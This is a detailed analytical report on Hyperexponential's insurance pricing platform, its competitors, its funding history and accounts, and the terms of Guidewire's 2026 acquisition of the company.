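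Forty insurers with 20 lines each could collect 400 results per group in a year, then wait for the claims to develop. hx has enough customers for such a study, but they would have to agree to share their results and keep half their lines on the old system for that year.

A quicker test uses old policies. An actuary could price 2,000 of them with both the old and the new model, withholding the later claims from both, and pick out those where the two prices differ most. If the new model is better, the policies it prices higher than the old one does should have produced worse loss ratios at the premiums the insurer charged. This would show whether the new model better separates good risks from bad ones, but not whether the actuary needed hx to build it.

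## What could an insurer use instead?

Few products do everything Hyperexponential (hx) does, but other products compete with each part of it. An insurer could keep its spreadsheets, buy software for part of the work, use the AI agents that core-system vendors such as Sapiens and Vertafore now sell, or build its own platform. Some of these options also work alongside hx.

| Option | Suits | Who writes the pricing logic | How far it goes from submission to bind | What it leaves out |
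|---|---|---|---|---|
| hx | Complex commercial and specialty lines | The insurer's actuaries | Submission to agreed price | Issuing policies, billing, claims |
| Spreadsheets | Unusual risks in small numbers | Actuaries or underwriters | Pricing only | Intake, approvals, shared records |
| Akur8, Earnix, WTW's Radar | Car, home and small business | Actuaries, with software that estimates the rates | Mostly setting rates; Earnix and Radar can also price live quotes | Reading submissions, negotiating terms |
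| Workbenches such as Send | Most commercial lines | Actuaries, in a separate pricing model | Submission to bind | The price calculation |
| Submission tools such as FurtherAI | Lines with long or messy submissions | Actuaries, in a separate pricing model | Submission to triage | Pricing and binding |
| Agents in core systems | Fairly standard products | The insurer's staff, within the vendor's system | Potentially all of it | Often, detailed models for complex risks |
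| In-house system | Whatever the insurer designs it for | The insurer's actuaries and engineers | As far as the insurer builds it | Outside support |

### When a spreadsheet is enough

Suppose three underwriters insure 60 film productions a year. If a platform saved half an hour on each, they would save 30 hours, less than one working week. Moving their pricing model out of Excel would probably take longer. A team pricing 6,000 risks a year would save 3,000 hours, the work of nearly two full-time employees.

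General AI assistants have also made spreadsheets easier to maintain, since they can explain an old formula or look for errors in a workbook. They don't stop underwriters from saving their own copies, but a team of three can agree to use one locked file.

### Fitting a model to claims

Akur8, Earnix and Radar started with a different problem, working out rates from large numbers of past claims. Akur8 described its method in Xceedance's *InsurTech Pricing Panel Discussion* (2022), slides for a Casualty Actuarial Society meeting. An actuary loads past policies and claims, and the software generates many candidate models. The actuary picks one by weighing accuracy against complexity, then adjusts the effect of each variable by hand, especially where there are few claims. Akur8 uses generalised linear models and close relatives, so the actuary can see how much each factor adds to the price.

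This works well when there are enough claims. A car insurer with 500,000 policies, a tenth of which produce a claim each year, has 50,000 claims a year. If it sorts drivers into 20 equal groups, each has about 2,500 claims, and chance typically moves that number by about 2%. A specialty insurer with 300 policies and the same claim rate has 30 claims a year, or 1.5 per group. Even after ten years, each group would have about 15 claims, with a typical random error of 26%. That error is too large for the software to reliably detect a 10% difference in risk between groups, and estimates of cost would be even less certain.

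An actuary pricing a few hundred complex risks therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as market-wide loss data, catastrophe models and underwriters' judgement. The program also has to handle layers, deductibles and terms that change during the negotiation. For the hotel group, Akur8 could help estimate the 0.06% rate from a large set of hotel claims, while hx would combine that rate with the group's own record and calculate a premium for the cover the group wants.

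The two companies are partners, but they also compete for insurers' budgets. Both list Canopius as a customer, in Akur8's case through its Vave business. Akur8's *Next-Gen Pricing and Reserving Platform* gives its customer count as over 300 insurers, compared with hx's 50 or more. It also advertises statistical work "up to 10x" faster, the same multiple that hx advertises for writing the program. Generali's French business gives a lower figure, saying that Akur8 builds models five times faster.

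An insurer of small shops has many similar policies, so it might get more from Akur8 than from hx. It could also consider Earnix and Radar, which can put new rates straight into live quotes.

### Buying the steps around the price

A workbench such as Send organises the underwriter's work from the broker's email to the bound policy, but gets the price from a separate model. Submission tools cover less of this work. FurtherAI extracts facts from documents, and Kalepa helps underwriters choose risks. The data company Verisk sells Underwriting Assistant, which its *Carriers adapt strategically as AI transforms insurance underwriting* presents as a way to bring AI into daily work. Verisk's *Win with GenAI* (2026) promotes automatic triage for small submissions so that underwriters can spend their time on bigger ones.

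These products compete directly with hx's Ingestion Agent and Triage. An insurer that is happy with its pricing models but has a backlog of unread emails could buy one of these products and keep its models. The products would help an insurer produce prices sooner, but they wouldn't fix bad pricing models.

Even ambitious designs for underwriting systems keep pricing models as a separate component. McKinsey's *The future underwriting operating system* describes a system that runs from a broker's email to an issued policy. It calculates a technical premium using a model that someone still has to write for each line of business. It then adjusts that premium for factors such as the broker's performance and market conditions, and recommends a price for a person to review.

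### Agents inside the core system

An insurer's core system already holds its policies and claims, so an agent inside that system needs fewer connections to other software. This is the main reason to buy from a core-system vendor, and Guidewire uses a similar argument to sell PricingCenter and UnderwritingCenter.

Vertafore makes AI agents for managing general agents, the American name for underwriting agencies. Its Change Request Agent compares versions of an application at renewal and summarises the changes, according to Beinsure's *Insurtech Vertafore launches Digital Underwriter AI agents for MGAs* (2026). For the hotel group, it should flag the extra hotel. The underwriter approves the summary before the software saves it. In Vertafore's preliminary tests, the agent cut review time by up to 70%, and errors and missed changes by up to 98%. Both figures are the vendor's best cases, published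 before the general release.

A second Vertafore agent comes closer to what hx does. An administrator describes a change to an insurance programme in ordinary English, the agent proposes the new configuration, and staff test it before saving it. That could be enough for an agency selling a standard policy to restaurants, but it is less likely to suit an actuary who wants to simulate losses across 500 buildings.

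Sapiens has put AI agents into its systems for underwriting, policies, billing and claims. Beinsure's *Sapiens launches AI-native platform for autonomous insurance workflows* (2026) reports that the first named customer, Continental General, works in life, annuity and long-term care insurance and is testing the tools that configure products and move old records. The company calls the early results promising, but they offer almost no evidence about pricing a commercial property risk.

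### Mosaic's system for smaller businesses

Mosaic, a Bermuda-based specialty insurer, launched a system called HALO in September 2026 to sell specialty cover to small and mid-sized businesses, starting with cyber and technology liability. Brokers can send submissions by email, through a portal or from their own software. HALO organises the data and adds to it, then automatically quotes, binds and issues eligible policies within minutes. It sends other submissions to underwriters. Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2026) describes HALO as Mosaic's own infrastructure, though it isn't clear how much of the code Mosaic's engineers wrote.

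Mosaic also says it can test and change prices, appetite and coverage rules within 24 to 48 hours, which is slower than the same-day release hx advertises. Both of Mosaic's figures describe what the system can do, rather than results measured on real submissions. Nobody can work out how much labour HALO saves until Mosaic reports the share of submissions that go through without an underwriter.

In an earlier claim about speed, Ravi Shankar of Mosaic says cyber quotes used to take two to three days and are now much quicker. Insurance Business' *Mosaic’s Ravi Shankar on data, AI and APIs to remake specialty underwriting* attributes this to better data, AI and direct links to other systems, so AI may account for only part of the improvement.

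### Hiscox and Google

Hiscox's London business built a platform called Hiscox AI Laboratories, or Hailo, and combined it with Google Cloud's AI and database tools, according to FF News' *Hiscox and Google Cloud Collaborate on AI in Lead Underwriting*. The system works on risks where Hiscox is the lead, the insurer that sets the terms when several share a policy. It extracts the facts from a broker's email and assesses the risk. Google's Gemini model then drafts a reply that includes the price, which an underwriter reviews, Insurance Times reported.

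The first line of business was sabotage and terrorism. Hiscox expected to produce a quote in three minutes instead of "up to three days", according to ITPro's *Hiscox is using generative AI to transform underwriting processes*. By November 2025, Paul Cooper, the chief financial officer, was saying that turnaround had fallen from about three days to around three minutes, and that about two-thirds of the line now went through the process (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025, *AI adoption drives productivity growth and opens business opportunities*). This is better evidence than a demonstration, because the system is handling most of a real line of business. But the three minutes may cover only the software's part, and the broker could wait hours longer if the draft has to wait for an underwriter.

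The gain seems to be smaller when measured across more of the company. Rosanes (2026), in *Hiscox cuts broker turnaround times 75% as AI rollout widens*, reports a reduction that would turn three days into 18 hours, which would still please brokers. Hiscox was also turning down underpriced American property and energy risks at the time, and a faster quote wouldn't have made those worth insuring.

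Cooper also told investors that the AI submissions process had raised productivity in Britain by 40% in December 2024, but did not define productivity. The figure could mean 40% more quotes per underwriter rather than 40% more policies sold. Hiscox plans to extend AI-assisted underwriting in its British retail business, according to Insurance Age's *Hiscox to boost UK retail productivity with augmented underwriting* (2026).

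Hiscox's accounts don't report the value of AI separately. Hiscox (2026) reports that a wider change programme brought in $45m in the first half of the year and cost $39m, a net gain of $6m. It expects the annual benefit to reach $200m in 2028. The $45m is about 1.4% of the $3.2bn of premium Hiscox wrote in those six months, and some of it would have come from changes unrelated to AI.

Hiscox is more cautious than Mosaic about letting software decide, at least in America. Mike Maletsky, who runs underwriting transformation there, says an underwriter gives the yes or no because specialty clients differ too much for data to describe them fully (Davis, 2026, *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*). He wants new underwriters to be willing to disagree with a model. Small marine cargo policies in London seem to be an exception. Cooper said Hiscox uses direct links with brokers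 to underwrite, quote and bind these almost instantly, and doubted whether it could have insured them economically by hand.

### Is it now cheap to build your own?

An insurer has to write its own pricing models even if it buys hx, so the choice is about the software around them. AI coding agents have made that software much cheaper to write. An agent could add a data-entry screen, a database and a log of each quote to the earlier hotel model in an afternoon. The insurer would own the result, could change it without waiting for a supplier, and wouldn't pay for features it never uses. Hx's own chief executive argues that the leading AI models are interchangeable and that the surrounding software matters most. That gives an insurer some reason to want to control that software.

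Cowbell, a cyber insurer, is one company that has taken this approach. It says its OMNI platform cut product development time from about eight months to as little as six weeks, according to Insurance Business' *Cowbell launches AI-native underwriting system*. Its example is a single new cyber product, so an insurer with 20 different lines might not see the same improvement.

Aviva decided against building its own platform because of the time it would take, but that was before coding agents were much use. An insurer may decide differently today.

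The main argument for buying is that the system will need maintenance after the first version works. Data suppliers change their APIs, a security tester finds a hole, and an auditor asks for the exact model behind a quote from three years ago. Many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January, so if the system fails on 30 December, somebody has to fix it that night. A software vendor can spread the cost of this work across its customers. If hx spent £10m a year on it, that would be £200,000 for each of 50 customers, and when one customer found a fault, hx would fix it for all of them.

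How much coding agents would save an insurer depends heavily on upkeep. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform would cost £2m to build without them and £1m a year to connect, secure, audit and support, for a total of £7m over five years. If coding agents cut the building cost by 80%, the total falls to £5.4m, a saving of only 23%. If they also halve the upkeep, it falls to £2.9m.

An insurer that bought hx would still have some upkeep, because it would have to connect hx to its other systems and help its underwriters. Suppose this costs £300,000 a year, or £150,000 with AI's help. The insurer should then pay at most £1.1m a year for a licence without coding agents, £780,000 if agents only make the first version cheaper, and £430,000 if they also halve the upkeep. Buying is therefore not necessarily cheaper, even though people who say that upkeep is most of the cost are probably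 right. Agents can update a broken connection or write a missing test, but they are less help with deciding who may approve a £200m risk or with taking responsibility when the system is wrong.

More than half of US states have adopted the NAIC's bulletin on AI, Davis reports, and it covers both bought and home-made tools, so regulation doesn't settle whether to buy or build either. hx provides much of the record-keeping ready-made. An insurer that builds its own tool has to design those records before it needs them, because it can't reconstruct an approval that nobody logged.

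### Which choice makes sense

A team with two or three pricing models and a few dozen risks a year should probably stay with spreadsheets. An insurer with thousands of similar policies and plenty of claims should look first at Akur8, Earnix or Radar. If the pricing models are sound but underwriters can't keep up with their email, a workbench or submission tool is a smaller purchase and easier to reverse. For standard products, AI agents from the insurer's existing core-system vendor make sense if the insurer has seen them work on its own kind of business.

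hx fits best where an insurer has many complex lines, actuaries who are willing to write code, and no wish to run a software team. The hotel group's insurer would qualify if it also had marine, cyber and energy models scattered across several hundred files.

Building its own system makes most sense for an insurer that already employs good engineers and either has enough premium to spread the cost, as Hiscox does, or sells a narrow enough range of products to keep the system simple, as Cowbell does. The insurer could start with one line of business and record the hours its staff spend on the system in the year after launch. If two engineers can keep it running with time to spare, the insurer can add a second line. If they spend the year fixing connections, the insurer will have lost much less than if it had moved all 20 lines at once.

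## How was Hyperexponential founded and funded?

Amrit Santhirasenan and Michael Johnson founded Hyperexponential (hx) in November 2017. Both were qualified actuaries who could write software and had more than a decade of experience at insurers, according to Highland Europe (2021), the investment firm that led hx's first large funding round. Santhirasenan started work in 2005 as an actuary at the insurer Catlin. Insurance Times reported that in 2013, as head of pricing analytics at the insurer Tokio Marine Kiln, he wanted to build pricing tools with open-source software in the cloud but couldn't find a suitable product.

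### From a kitchen to the Lloyd's Lab

The company began as two people working in Santhirasenan's kitchen, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Amrit Santhirasenan*. It raised £800,000 in May 2018 by selling shares at £3 each, according to CompTrack's *HYPEREXPONENTIAL LTD*, a page compiled from British company filings.

In 2019, hx joined the third cohort of the Lloyd's Lab, a programme in which start-ups develop products with insurers in the Lloyd's market. The Lab gave hx, a small company, a place to show insurers that it could move their working models out of older systems, which it needed to convince them of. For one mentor, hx built a pricing model in 32 hours, which Lloyd's describes as ten times faster than the industry average. That implies an average of 320 hours, or about eight working weeks. Lloyd's doesn't explain where the average comes from or how complex the model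 was.

This tenfold claim predates hx's first AI tools by more than five years. hx now also claims an improvement of up to tenfold for its Actuarial Agent. If the two gains multiplied, a 320-hour model would take just over three hours, but no customer has reported anything close to that.

The Lab also introduced hx to possible partners, such as the software company Inari. According to the job site Otta, hx later set up a partnership programme, Renew Connect, to link its software with products like Inari's. These ready-made links were one reason Conduit Re chose hx.

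Conduit, which adopted hx before opening in December 2020, is also the earliest named customer whose adoption can be dated. By mid-2021, hx's clients included household-name insurers, Lloyd's syndicates and new underwriting agencies, but the funding announcement named none of them.

### The Series A

On 30 June 2021, hx announced an $18m Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture funding. It named only the lead investor, Highland Europe. Highland nearly missed the deal. According to Highland Europe's *Amrit Santhirasenan*, hx had about 20 people in Peckham, south London, and already had several written offers from investors when Highland partner Laurence Garrett met Santhirasenan.

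hx was already profitable and had won its customers without any dedicated sales staff. It planned to spend the money on product development, engineers and its first commercial team. The larger bank balance was useful in itself, because an insurer that puts all its pricing models on one supplier's software needs to know that the supplier will still exist in five years.

According to the announcement, hx's clients would account for about $50bn of premium in 2021. But in autumn 2023, hx said insurers wrote just over $22bn a year in hx Renew. The 2021 figure most likely covered everything hx's clients sold, including policies they priced elsewhere.

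### The Series B

hx announced a much larger round of $73m on 11 January 2024. Battery Ventures led it, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) joined, and Highland increased its stake. Marcus Ryu, the Battery partner who joined hx's board, had co-founded Guidewire and been its chief executive.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 June 2021 | 11 January 2024 |
| Amount | $18m | $73m (£57.3m) |
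| Lead investor | Highland Europe | Battery Ventures |
| Other investors | None named | a16z, Highland Europe |
| Stated purpose | Product development, engineers, a first commercial team | A New York office, about 200 staff, products for new insurance markets |

Investment in British insurance start-ups fell from £891m in 2021 to £206m in 2023, according to McKinsey's *The UK insurtech landscape*. The hx round equalled more than a quarter of the 2023 total.

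Santhirasenan told UKTN's *Andreessen Horowitz backs insurtech Hyperexponential in £57m round* (2024) that hx had "more cash-on-hand than we've raised" and wanted investors who knew its target markets. Ryu and a16z's Angela Strange fitted that description, but wanting their expertise doesn't explain why hx raised as much as $73m. hx also planned to roughly double its staff, which would have used up its cash quickly.

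### Did existing shareholders sell some of their shares?

The two rounds add up to $91m, the total given in StartupIntros' *Series B funding round for Hyperexponential raising $73M in January 2024*. PitchBook, a company that tracks private investments, puts the total at nearly $90m. Rounding or exchange rates could explain the difference.

Another possibility is that PitchBook counts only new shares. A company receives money when investors buy new shares, but not when they buy existing shares from founders, staff or earlier backers. CompTrack lists £10.0m of new shares in April 2021, when two Highland partners joined the board. That was about $14m, not $18m. Adding the 2018 money and the Series B brings the total to roughly $88m.

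The accounts suggest that the new investors in the Series B also bought shares from existing holders, probably spending at least £11m on them. If hx had received the full £57.3m on top of the cash it already had, it should have had at least £68m soon afterwards. Its total assets were only about £57.2m on 31 January 2024 and were lower still a year later, so a late payment is unlikely to explain the gap.

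There is no sign of a later funding round. StartupIntros lists only these two, and the one later share issue on CompTrack raised £267 in August 2024, at a penny a share, probably from employees exercising share options. But CompTrack's list omits the Series B shares, so another sale could be missing too.

### What the accounts show

hx's financial year ends on 31 January, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for HYPEREXPONENTIAL LTD (11044276)*. The figures below come from CompTrack's summary of the accounts for the year to January 2025, with the earlier year worked out from the changes it gives. The same page has a table showing revenue of £142.3m and 1,247 employees. This is evidently sample data, since the page also gives hx's website as example.com. The summary is more believable because it roughly matches the staff numbers that hx gave to the press.

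| | Year to January 2024 | Year to January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £15.1m | £24.4m | +61% |
| Employees | 95 | 133 | +40% |
| Turnover per employee | £159,000 | £183,000 | +15% |
| Cash at year end | £44.8m | £32.5m | −27% |
| Net assets at year end | £29.8m | £26.0m | −13% |

hx probably lost money in the second year, though the summary doesn't include a profit or loss figure. Its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) fell by £3.7m in a year when it raised almost nothing from new shares, so unless it paid a dividend or bought back shares, it made a loss of about that size. That would be 15% of turnover, which is modest for a software company opening in a new country.

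Cash fell by £12.3m, but a rise of about £10m in other assets offset most of that. Customers may have owed hx more at the end of the year, or hx may have moved cash into longer-term deposits.

### Did sales really grow tenfold?

At its Series B, hx said that sales had grown tenfold since its Series A in mid-2021 and that it remained profitable, according to Tech.eu's *Andreessen Horowitz backs insurtech startup hyperexponential in $73m round* (2024). The probable loss came later, so it doesn't contradict the claim of profitability.

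If "sales" means annual turnover, growing tenfold to £15.1m implies that turnover started at about £1.5m. With the 30 staff hx had by June 2021, that would have been £50,000 per employee. A London software company could hardly have paid its engineers on that, let alone made a profit. The claim is more plausible if hx measured from the year to January 2021, when the team was smaller. "Sales" could also mean the value of contracts signed, which usually exceeds turnover in a growing company.

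On any of these readings, hx grew quickly and then more slowly. Tenfold growth over three years is about 115% a year, compared with 61% in the year after the Series B. But hx added £9.3m of turnover in that year, several times its entire turnover at the start of the three years.

### Why investors wanted it

Investors liked that the founders had done the same job as their customers. a16z argued that earlier pricing tools had failed to give actuaries and underwriters a simple, modern place to work, and that hx could become the "operating system for pricing risk". Strange told Reuters that insurers "will pay a lot of money" for software that solves their problems (Coulter, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz Backs British Insurance Startup in $73M Funding Round*).

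So far, hx's customers haven't paid it much relative to the premiums involved. Its turnover of £24.4m was about $31m, and in 2025 it said that customers had $60bn of annual premium "contracted" on its platform. Its turnover was therefore about 0.05% of that premium, which would be about £100 on the hotel group's £200,000 policy.

One point in the investors' favor is that hx has room to raise its prices. a16z says that poor pricing costs insurers 6% of premium, and hx would pay for itself by recovering less than a hundredth of that. hx would still have room to charge more if a16z's figure were several times too high.

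But it also shows why hx needed more to sell. In 2021, Santhirasenan described commercial insurance as a $700bn industry. If hx priced every policy and charged 0.05% of that total, it would earn about $350m a year, and no supplier wins every customer. To grow beyond that, hx would have to charge more, take on more of the underwriter's work, or move into other kinds of insurance, and it has tried at least the last two.

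### New York and small businesses

hx already had a second office in Warsaw by September 2023, as Insurance Journal reported. It planned to open in New York during 2024 and had done so by that autumn. Santhirasenan told Insurance Times that specialty and commercial risks in Britain and America have a lot in common, unlike personal insurance. If so, hx could sell much the same software in both countries, though American customers might need extra work to meet state rules on rates.

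About 60% of hx's business was still in Britain and Europe at that point. The other 40% presumably included Conduit in Bermuda, so it may not all have been American. hx has since named American customers such as Markel and Bowhead, but hasn't published its American revenue.

hx fell behind its hiring plan. It had 120 staff at the time of the Series B and aimed for more than 200 within a year, according to Insurtech Insights' *hyperexponential Raises US$73 Million in its Series B Round*. In autumn 2024 it had 160. The accounts show a lower figure, 133, probably because British companies report their average headcount over the year. Missing the target may have been sensible, since turnover grew faster than staff and hx was probably already making a loss.

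It is harder to tell whether hx succeeded with small businesses, the other market it named in 2024. Santhirasenan said that autumn hx was seeing demand from this sector in Britain, but all six of its published case studies concern specialty insurance, large corporate clients or reinsurance. An insurer of small shops may collect only £500 per policy, so it can't afford half an hour of an underwriter's time on each one. It needs software that quotes automatically, and hx has to compete with companies such as Earnix and WTW that already sell it.

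### From pricing software to "AI-native" platform

hx has changed its description of itself several times. In 2021, it sold "mathematical modelling software", and its funding announcement didn't mention AI at all. By 2023, it was a "pricing decision intelligence" company, a term that put more weight on what insurers could learn from their stored prices. Santhirasenan was still describing a cloud-based pricing platform for actuaries and underwriters in autumn 2024, although he also said he was optimistic about AI.

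hx launched its first AI tools in March 2025, after years of selling pricing software. Guidewire nonetheless described hx as an "AI-native" underwriting and pricing platform in its October 2026 filing on the acquisition, according to secwatch.observer. The term usually means that a company built its product around AI from the start.

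## Why is Guidewire buying Hyperexponential, and on what terms?

Guidewire (2026) presented its purchase of Hyperexponential (hx) as a way to lead the industry's move to "agentic underwriting", its term for AI agents that assess and price risks alongside underwriters and actuaries. But Guidewire already sells pricing software, underwriting software and tools for building AI agents, so it isn't obvious why it should spend $1.7bn on more.

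### What Guidewire sells

Guidewire's main product is InsuranceSuite, a set of core systems. At the hotel group's insurer, PolicyCenter would issue the policy, BillingCenter would collect the £200,000 and ClaimCenter would handle the kitchen fire claim. hx leaves all three jobs to other software.

Insurers seldom replace a core system, because they would have to move every policy and claim to the new one. Guidewire loses less than 1.5% of its annual recurring revenue (ARR) from existing customers each year, according to StockStory's *GWRE Q2 Deep Dive* (2026). ARR is the yearly value of the recurring parts of contracts in force on a given date. Guidewire includes term licences, subscriptions, support and hosting in ARR, according to Insider Monkey's *Guidewire (GWRE) Grew Fiscal 2026 ARR 19%*.

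Guidewire's growth seems to come mostly from existing customers. Guidewire (2025) counted more than 570 insurers in 42 countries in March 2025, and Insurance Journal reported more than 570 in 44 countries in October 2026. Yet annual recurring revenue grew by 19% in the year to July 2026. The counts are rounded, so Guidewire may have added some customers, but a company in this position needs more products to sell to the same insurers.

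### The terms

Guidewire announced the deal on 27 October 2026 and filed a summary with the US securities regulator the same morning. The table combines details from EconoTimes' *Guidewire Agrees to Buy hyperexponential for Up to $2.1 Billion* (2026) and secwatch.observer. Its sterling figures come from Hughes's *Guidewire pays £1.2bn for Hyperexponential* (2026).

| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
| Base price | $1.7bn (£1.27bn) in cash for all of hx's shares |
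| Adjustments | hx's working capital, cash, debt and certain retention amounts |
| Later payment | Up to $400m (£300m) if hx meets recurring revenue targets after the deal closes |
| Loan | $1bn from Bank of America and Citibank, secured and due on 2 December 2029 |
| Guidewire's own cash | About $700m, before adjustments and fees |
| Conditions | None for the purchase, and limited ones for the loan |

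The adjustments are probably small compared with the price. A buyer usually pays extra for any cash in the company and deducts its debts. If hx still had the £32.5m it held in January 2025 and owed nothing, the cash would add about $44m to the price. The retention amounts are probably payments to employees who stay.

Guidewire made a bigger commitment by agreeing to a deal with no closing conditions. It can't withdraw if a regulator causes a delay or hx has a bad quarter. It must also pay even if the banks don't lend, which is a risk because they have kept some conditions of their own.

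By 3 December, the deal had not closed. 24/7 Wall St. reported that day that the companies still expected to complete it in December.

Guidewire would have to start repaying the loan, at 5% or $50m a year, after the fifth full quarter following the closing, which probably means spring 2028. Unless it repaid early, it would have repaid less than $100m by the due date, leaving more than $900m to pay or refinance at once.

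The $400m depends on recurring revenue, so hx's shareholders gain from signing and keeping contracts, whether or not those contracts are profitable. Neither EconoTimes nor secwatch.observer gives the targets or their dates. The two sides also need a way to count revenue from bundles. If an insurer pays $3m a year for InsuranceSuite and hx together, counting $1m of that as hx's revenue brings the sellers closer to their target than counting $500,000.

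### How big is hx?

hx doesn't publish its ARR, but Guidewire's forecast gives a good clue. Guidewire expects the purchase to add at least 650 basis points, or 6.5 percentage points, to its ARR growth in fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 July 2027. Its ARR at the start of that year was $1.237bn at current exchange rates, according to Insider Monkey, so

hx's ARR in July 2027 = 6.5% × $1.237bn = about $80m

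price / ARR = $1.7bn / $80m = about 21

Guidewire forecasts "at least" 6.5 points, so if the forecast is right, $80m is a minimum and 21 is a maximum. But both figures use the ARR hx is expected to have more than seven months after the closing. If hx is growing, its ARR would be lower when Guidewire pays for the company.

hx's accounts allow a rough estimate of that growth. Its turnover was £24.4m in the year to January 2025, a period centred on summer 2024. At the exchange rate Hughes used, $80m is about £60m. Going from £24.4m to £60m in three years takes growth of about 35% a year, which is believable for a company that grew by 61% in its last published year. Turnover and ARR measure different things, so this is only a rough check.

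| Assumed growth to July 2027, per year | hx's ARR in mid-December 2026 | Base price as a multiple of ARR |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80m | 21 |
| 35% | $67m | 26 |
| 60% | $60m | 28 |

For comparison, StockStory put Guidewire's market value at $16.9bn in early September, or about 14 times its ARR. That figure seems to predate a sharp fall in the share price, which would have lowered the multiple to about 11. Investors usually pay a higher multiple for faster growth, and hx is probably growing about twice as fast as Guidewire.

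With $67m of ARR and more than 50 customers, hx earns at most about $1.3m a year from the average customer. The same calculation for Guidewire gives at most $2.2m. Insurers therefore seem to pay hx more than half as much for pricing and underwriting as they pay Guidewire for core systems, though a few large contracts could distort either average.

If one in ten of Guidewire's 570 customers bought hx at $1.3m a year, that would add about $75m a year and more than double hx's size. But many of those customers sell mainly car and home insurance and have little use for hx, and some already have it.

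### The forecast for fiscal 2028

The 6.5 points are "inorganic" growth, which means they come from the acquisition itself. If hx has $80m of contracts in July 2027, Guidewire's ARR will be $80m higher even if hx never signs another customer. The forecast for the following year is more informative because it covers organic growth, the growth of businesses Guidewire already owns. Guidewire expects hx to add at least 1.5 percentage points to that growth from fiscal 2028.

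That could mean either of two things. Suppose Guidewire's existing business grows 15% a year, so the combined company starts fiscal 2028 with about $1.5bn of ARR.

| Meaning of the forecast | New ARR from hx | hx's growth |
|---|---|---|
| hx's new contracts equal 1.5% of the combined ARR | $23m | 28% |
| The combined company grows 1.5 points faster than it would without hx | $35m | 43% |

At $1.3m per customer, hx would need roughly 17 to 27 new customers to produce this growth. It has won just over 50 in nine years, so that would be a lot for one year. But existing customers can move more lines onto the platform or buy the AI agents, and Guidewire has a much larger sales force to help find new customers.

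### What it costs Guidewire's shareholders

24/7 Wall St. reports that hx will reduce Guidewire's non-GAAP operating income by about $15m. The article doesn't give the period, but it is probably the rest of fiscal 2027. Guidewire made $111m on the same measure in the quarter to July 2026 alone, so it can easily absorb the reduction.

A $15m loss would be large for hx. If the deal closes in mid-December and hx's ARR rises from $67m to $80m by July, hx should bring in about $46m of revenue over that period, so the loss would be about a third of revenue. In the year to January 2025, hx's loss was probably only about 15% of turnover. Either hx has been spending more on growth, or the $15m includes Guidewire's costs of combining the companies.

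The $46m equals about 3% of Guidewire's fiscal 2026 revenue of $1.48bn, while the purchase adds 6.5 points to ARR growth. The purchase looks larger in ARR than in revenue because ARR on 31 July counts a full year of hx's contracts, even though Guidewire will have owned the company for less than eight months.

Operating income leaves out interest, and non-GAAP figures usually leave out other costs of an acquisition too. At an assumed rate of 6%, interest on the loan would be $60m a year, four times the $15m. Guidewire will also stop earning interest on the $700m of cash.

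Investors were already nervous about Guidewire's growth. After its September results, the shares fell 16%, from $202.86 to $170.01, according to StockStory. Revenue had beaten expectations, but the forecast for the next quarter was 3.3% below analysts' estimates. Guidewire also warned that more of the revenue from recent contracts would arrive in their second to fifth years. It announced the hx deal less than eight weeks later. The purchase adds 6.5 points of growth at once, which is convenient when investors are worried about growth, although negotiations may have begun well before September.

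The shares fell again after the 3 December results, which also beat expectations. 24/7 Wall St. reports that investors were weighing the cost of combining hx with Guidewire. In the same announcement, Guidewire issued new forecasts and reported negative free cash flow, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to hx.

### Why does Guidewire need another pricing engine?

hx is Guidewire's third purchase in this area in 19 months. In March 2025, Guidewire agreed to buy Quantee, a Polish start-up that made "dynamic pricing" software. It used Quantee to develop PricingCenter, in which insurers set rates and price quotes in real time. StockStory reports that Nationwide, a large American insurer, has signed a contract of several years for PricingCenter.

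In March 2025, Guidewire was also planning AI for underwriters that would extract the data from a new submission, add to it and summarise it. Guidewire (2025) later reported launching new pricing and underwriting products at that year's customer conference. UnderwritingCenter is evidently the result of those plans.

That October, Guidewire (2025) agreed to buy ProNavigator, which finds an insurer's own guidance and shows it to staff as they work. An underwriter could use it to check whether the insurer requires sprinklers in old hotel kitchens. ProNavigator won 14 contracts in the quarter to July 2026, according to StockStory. In August 2026, Guidewire announced its Qusar release, which helps insurers build and control their own AI agents.

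| Guidewire product | Overlap with hx | How the two could fit together |
|---|---|---|
| PricingCenter | hx Renew also runs actuaries' pricing models | PricingCenter for car, home and small business; hx for complex risks |
| UnderwritingCenter | hx's Ingestion Agent, Triage and Underwriting Agent also read and assess submissions | UnderwritingCenter prepares the file; hx calculates the price |
| ProNavigator | Hyperoperator also answers underwriters' questions | ProNavigator finds the written rule; hx applies it to the price |
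| Agent framework | Hyperoperator also coordinates agents | Guidewire's agents run pricing models in hx |

The overlap with PricingCenter is probably smaller than it looks. Insurers mainly use dynamic pricing to adjust rates for large numbers of similar policies, not for negotiated risks like the hotel group. Guidewire could have extended PricingCenter to cover such risks, but it would have had to build the tools and persuade specialty insurers to trust them, whereas hx already has those insurers as customers.

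The underwriting tools overlap much more. UnderwritingCenter and hx's agents both turn a broker's email into information an underwriter can use, and an insurer doesn't need two products to extract the same hotel values. If Guidewire keeps selling both, they could also produce conflicting answers. Guidewire will probably have to merge them or choose one.

Mike Rosenbaum, Guidewire's chief executive, gave another reason to want hx the day after the announcement. He is starting to think of AI agents as "first-party consumers" of Guidewire's platform (Hughes, 2026, *Guidewire eyes AI agents as consumers of platform*). That means designing software for agents to use directly, as well as for people. An agent that has read the hotel group's submission could then get the premium from hx's fixed code.

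### What would owning hx add to a partnership?

The two companies were already partners, so a shared customer could build a link that sent the hotel group's agreed price and terms to PolicyCenter.

The more valuable link goes the other way, from ClaimCenter back to hx, and would let an actuary compare the hotel group's claims with the £130,000 that the model predicted. If Guidewire built this link into its products, each customer could check its predictions without first running a data project. This may be the best product argument for the deal, because better feedback would improve the prices, whereas most of hx's published results are about speed.

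None of this strictly requires Guidewire to own hx, since two partners can agree on a standard record for a policy. But partners often give such work lower priority than their own products, and hx also had to serve Guidewire's rivals. As the owner, Guidewire can order the work done, sell both products in one contract and keep all the revenue.

Sompo may be an early test of linking the two companies' products. In February 2026, Guidewire (2026) announced a long-term agreement for the Japanese insurer to use its cloud platform around the world. Sompo's logo also appears on hx's customer page. But different parts of the group may use the two products, in which case they would gain little from a link.

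### What changes for insurers with another core system?

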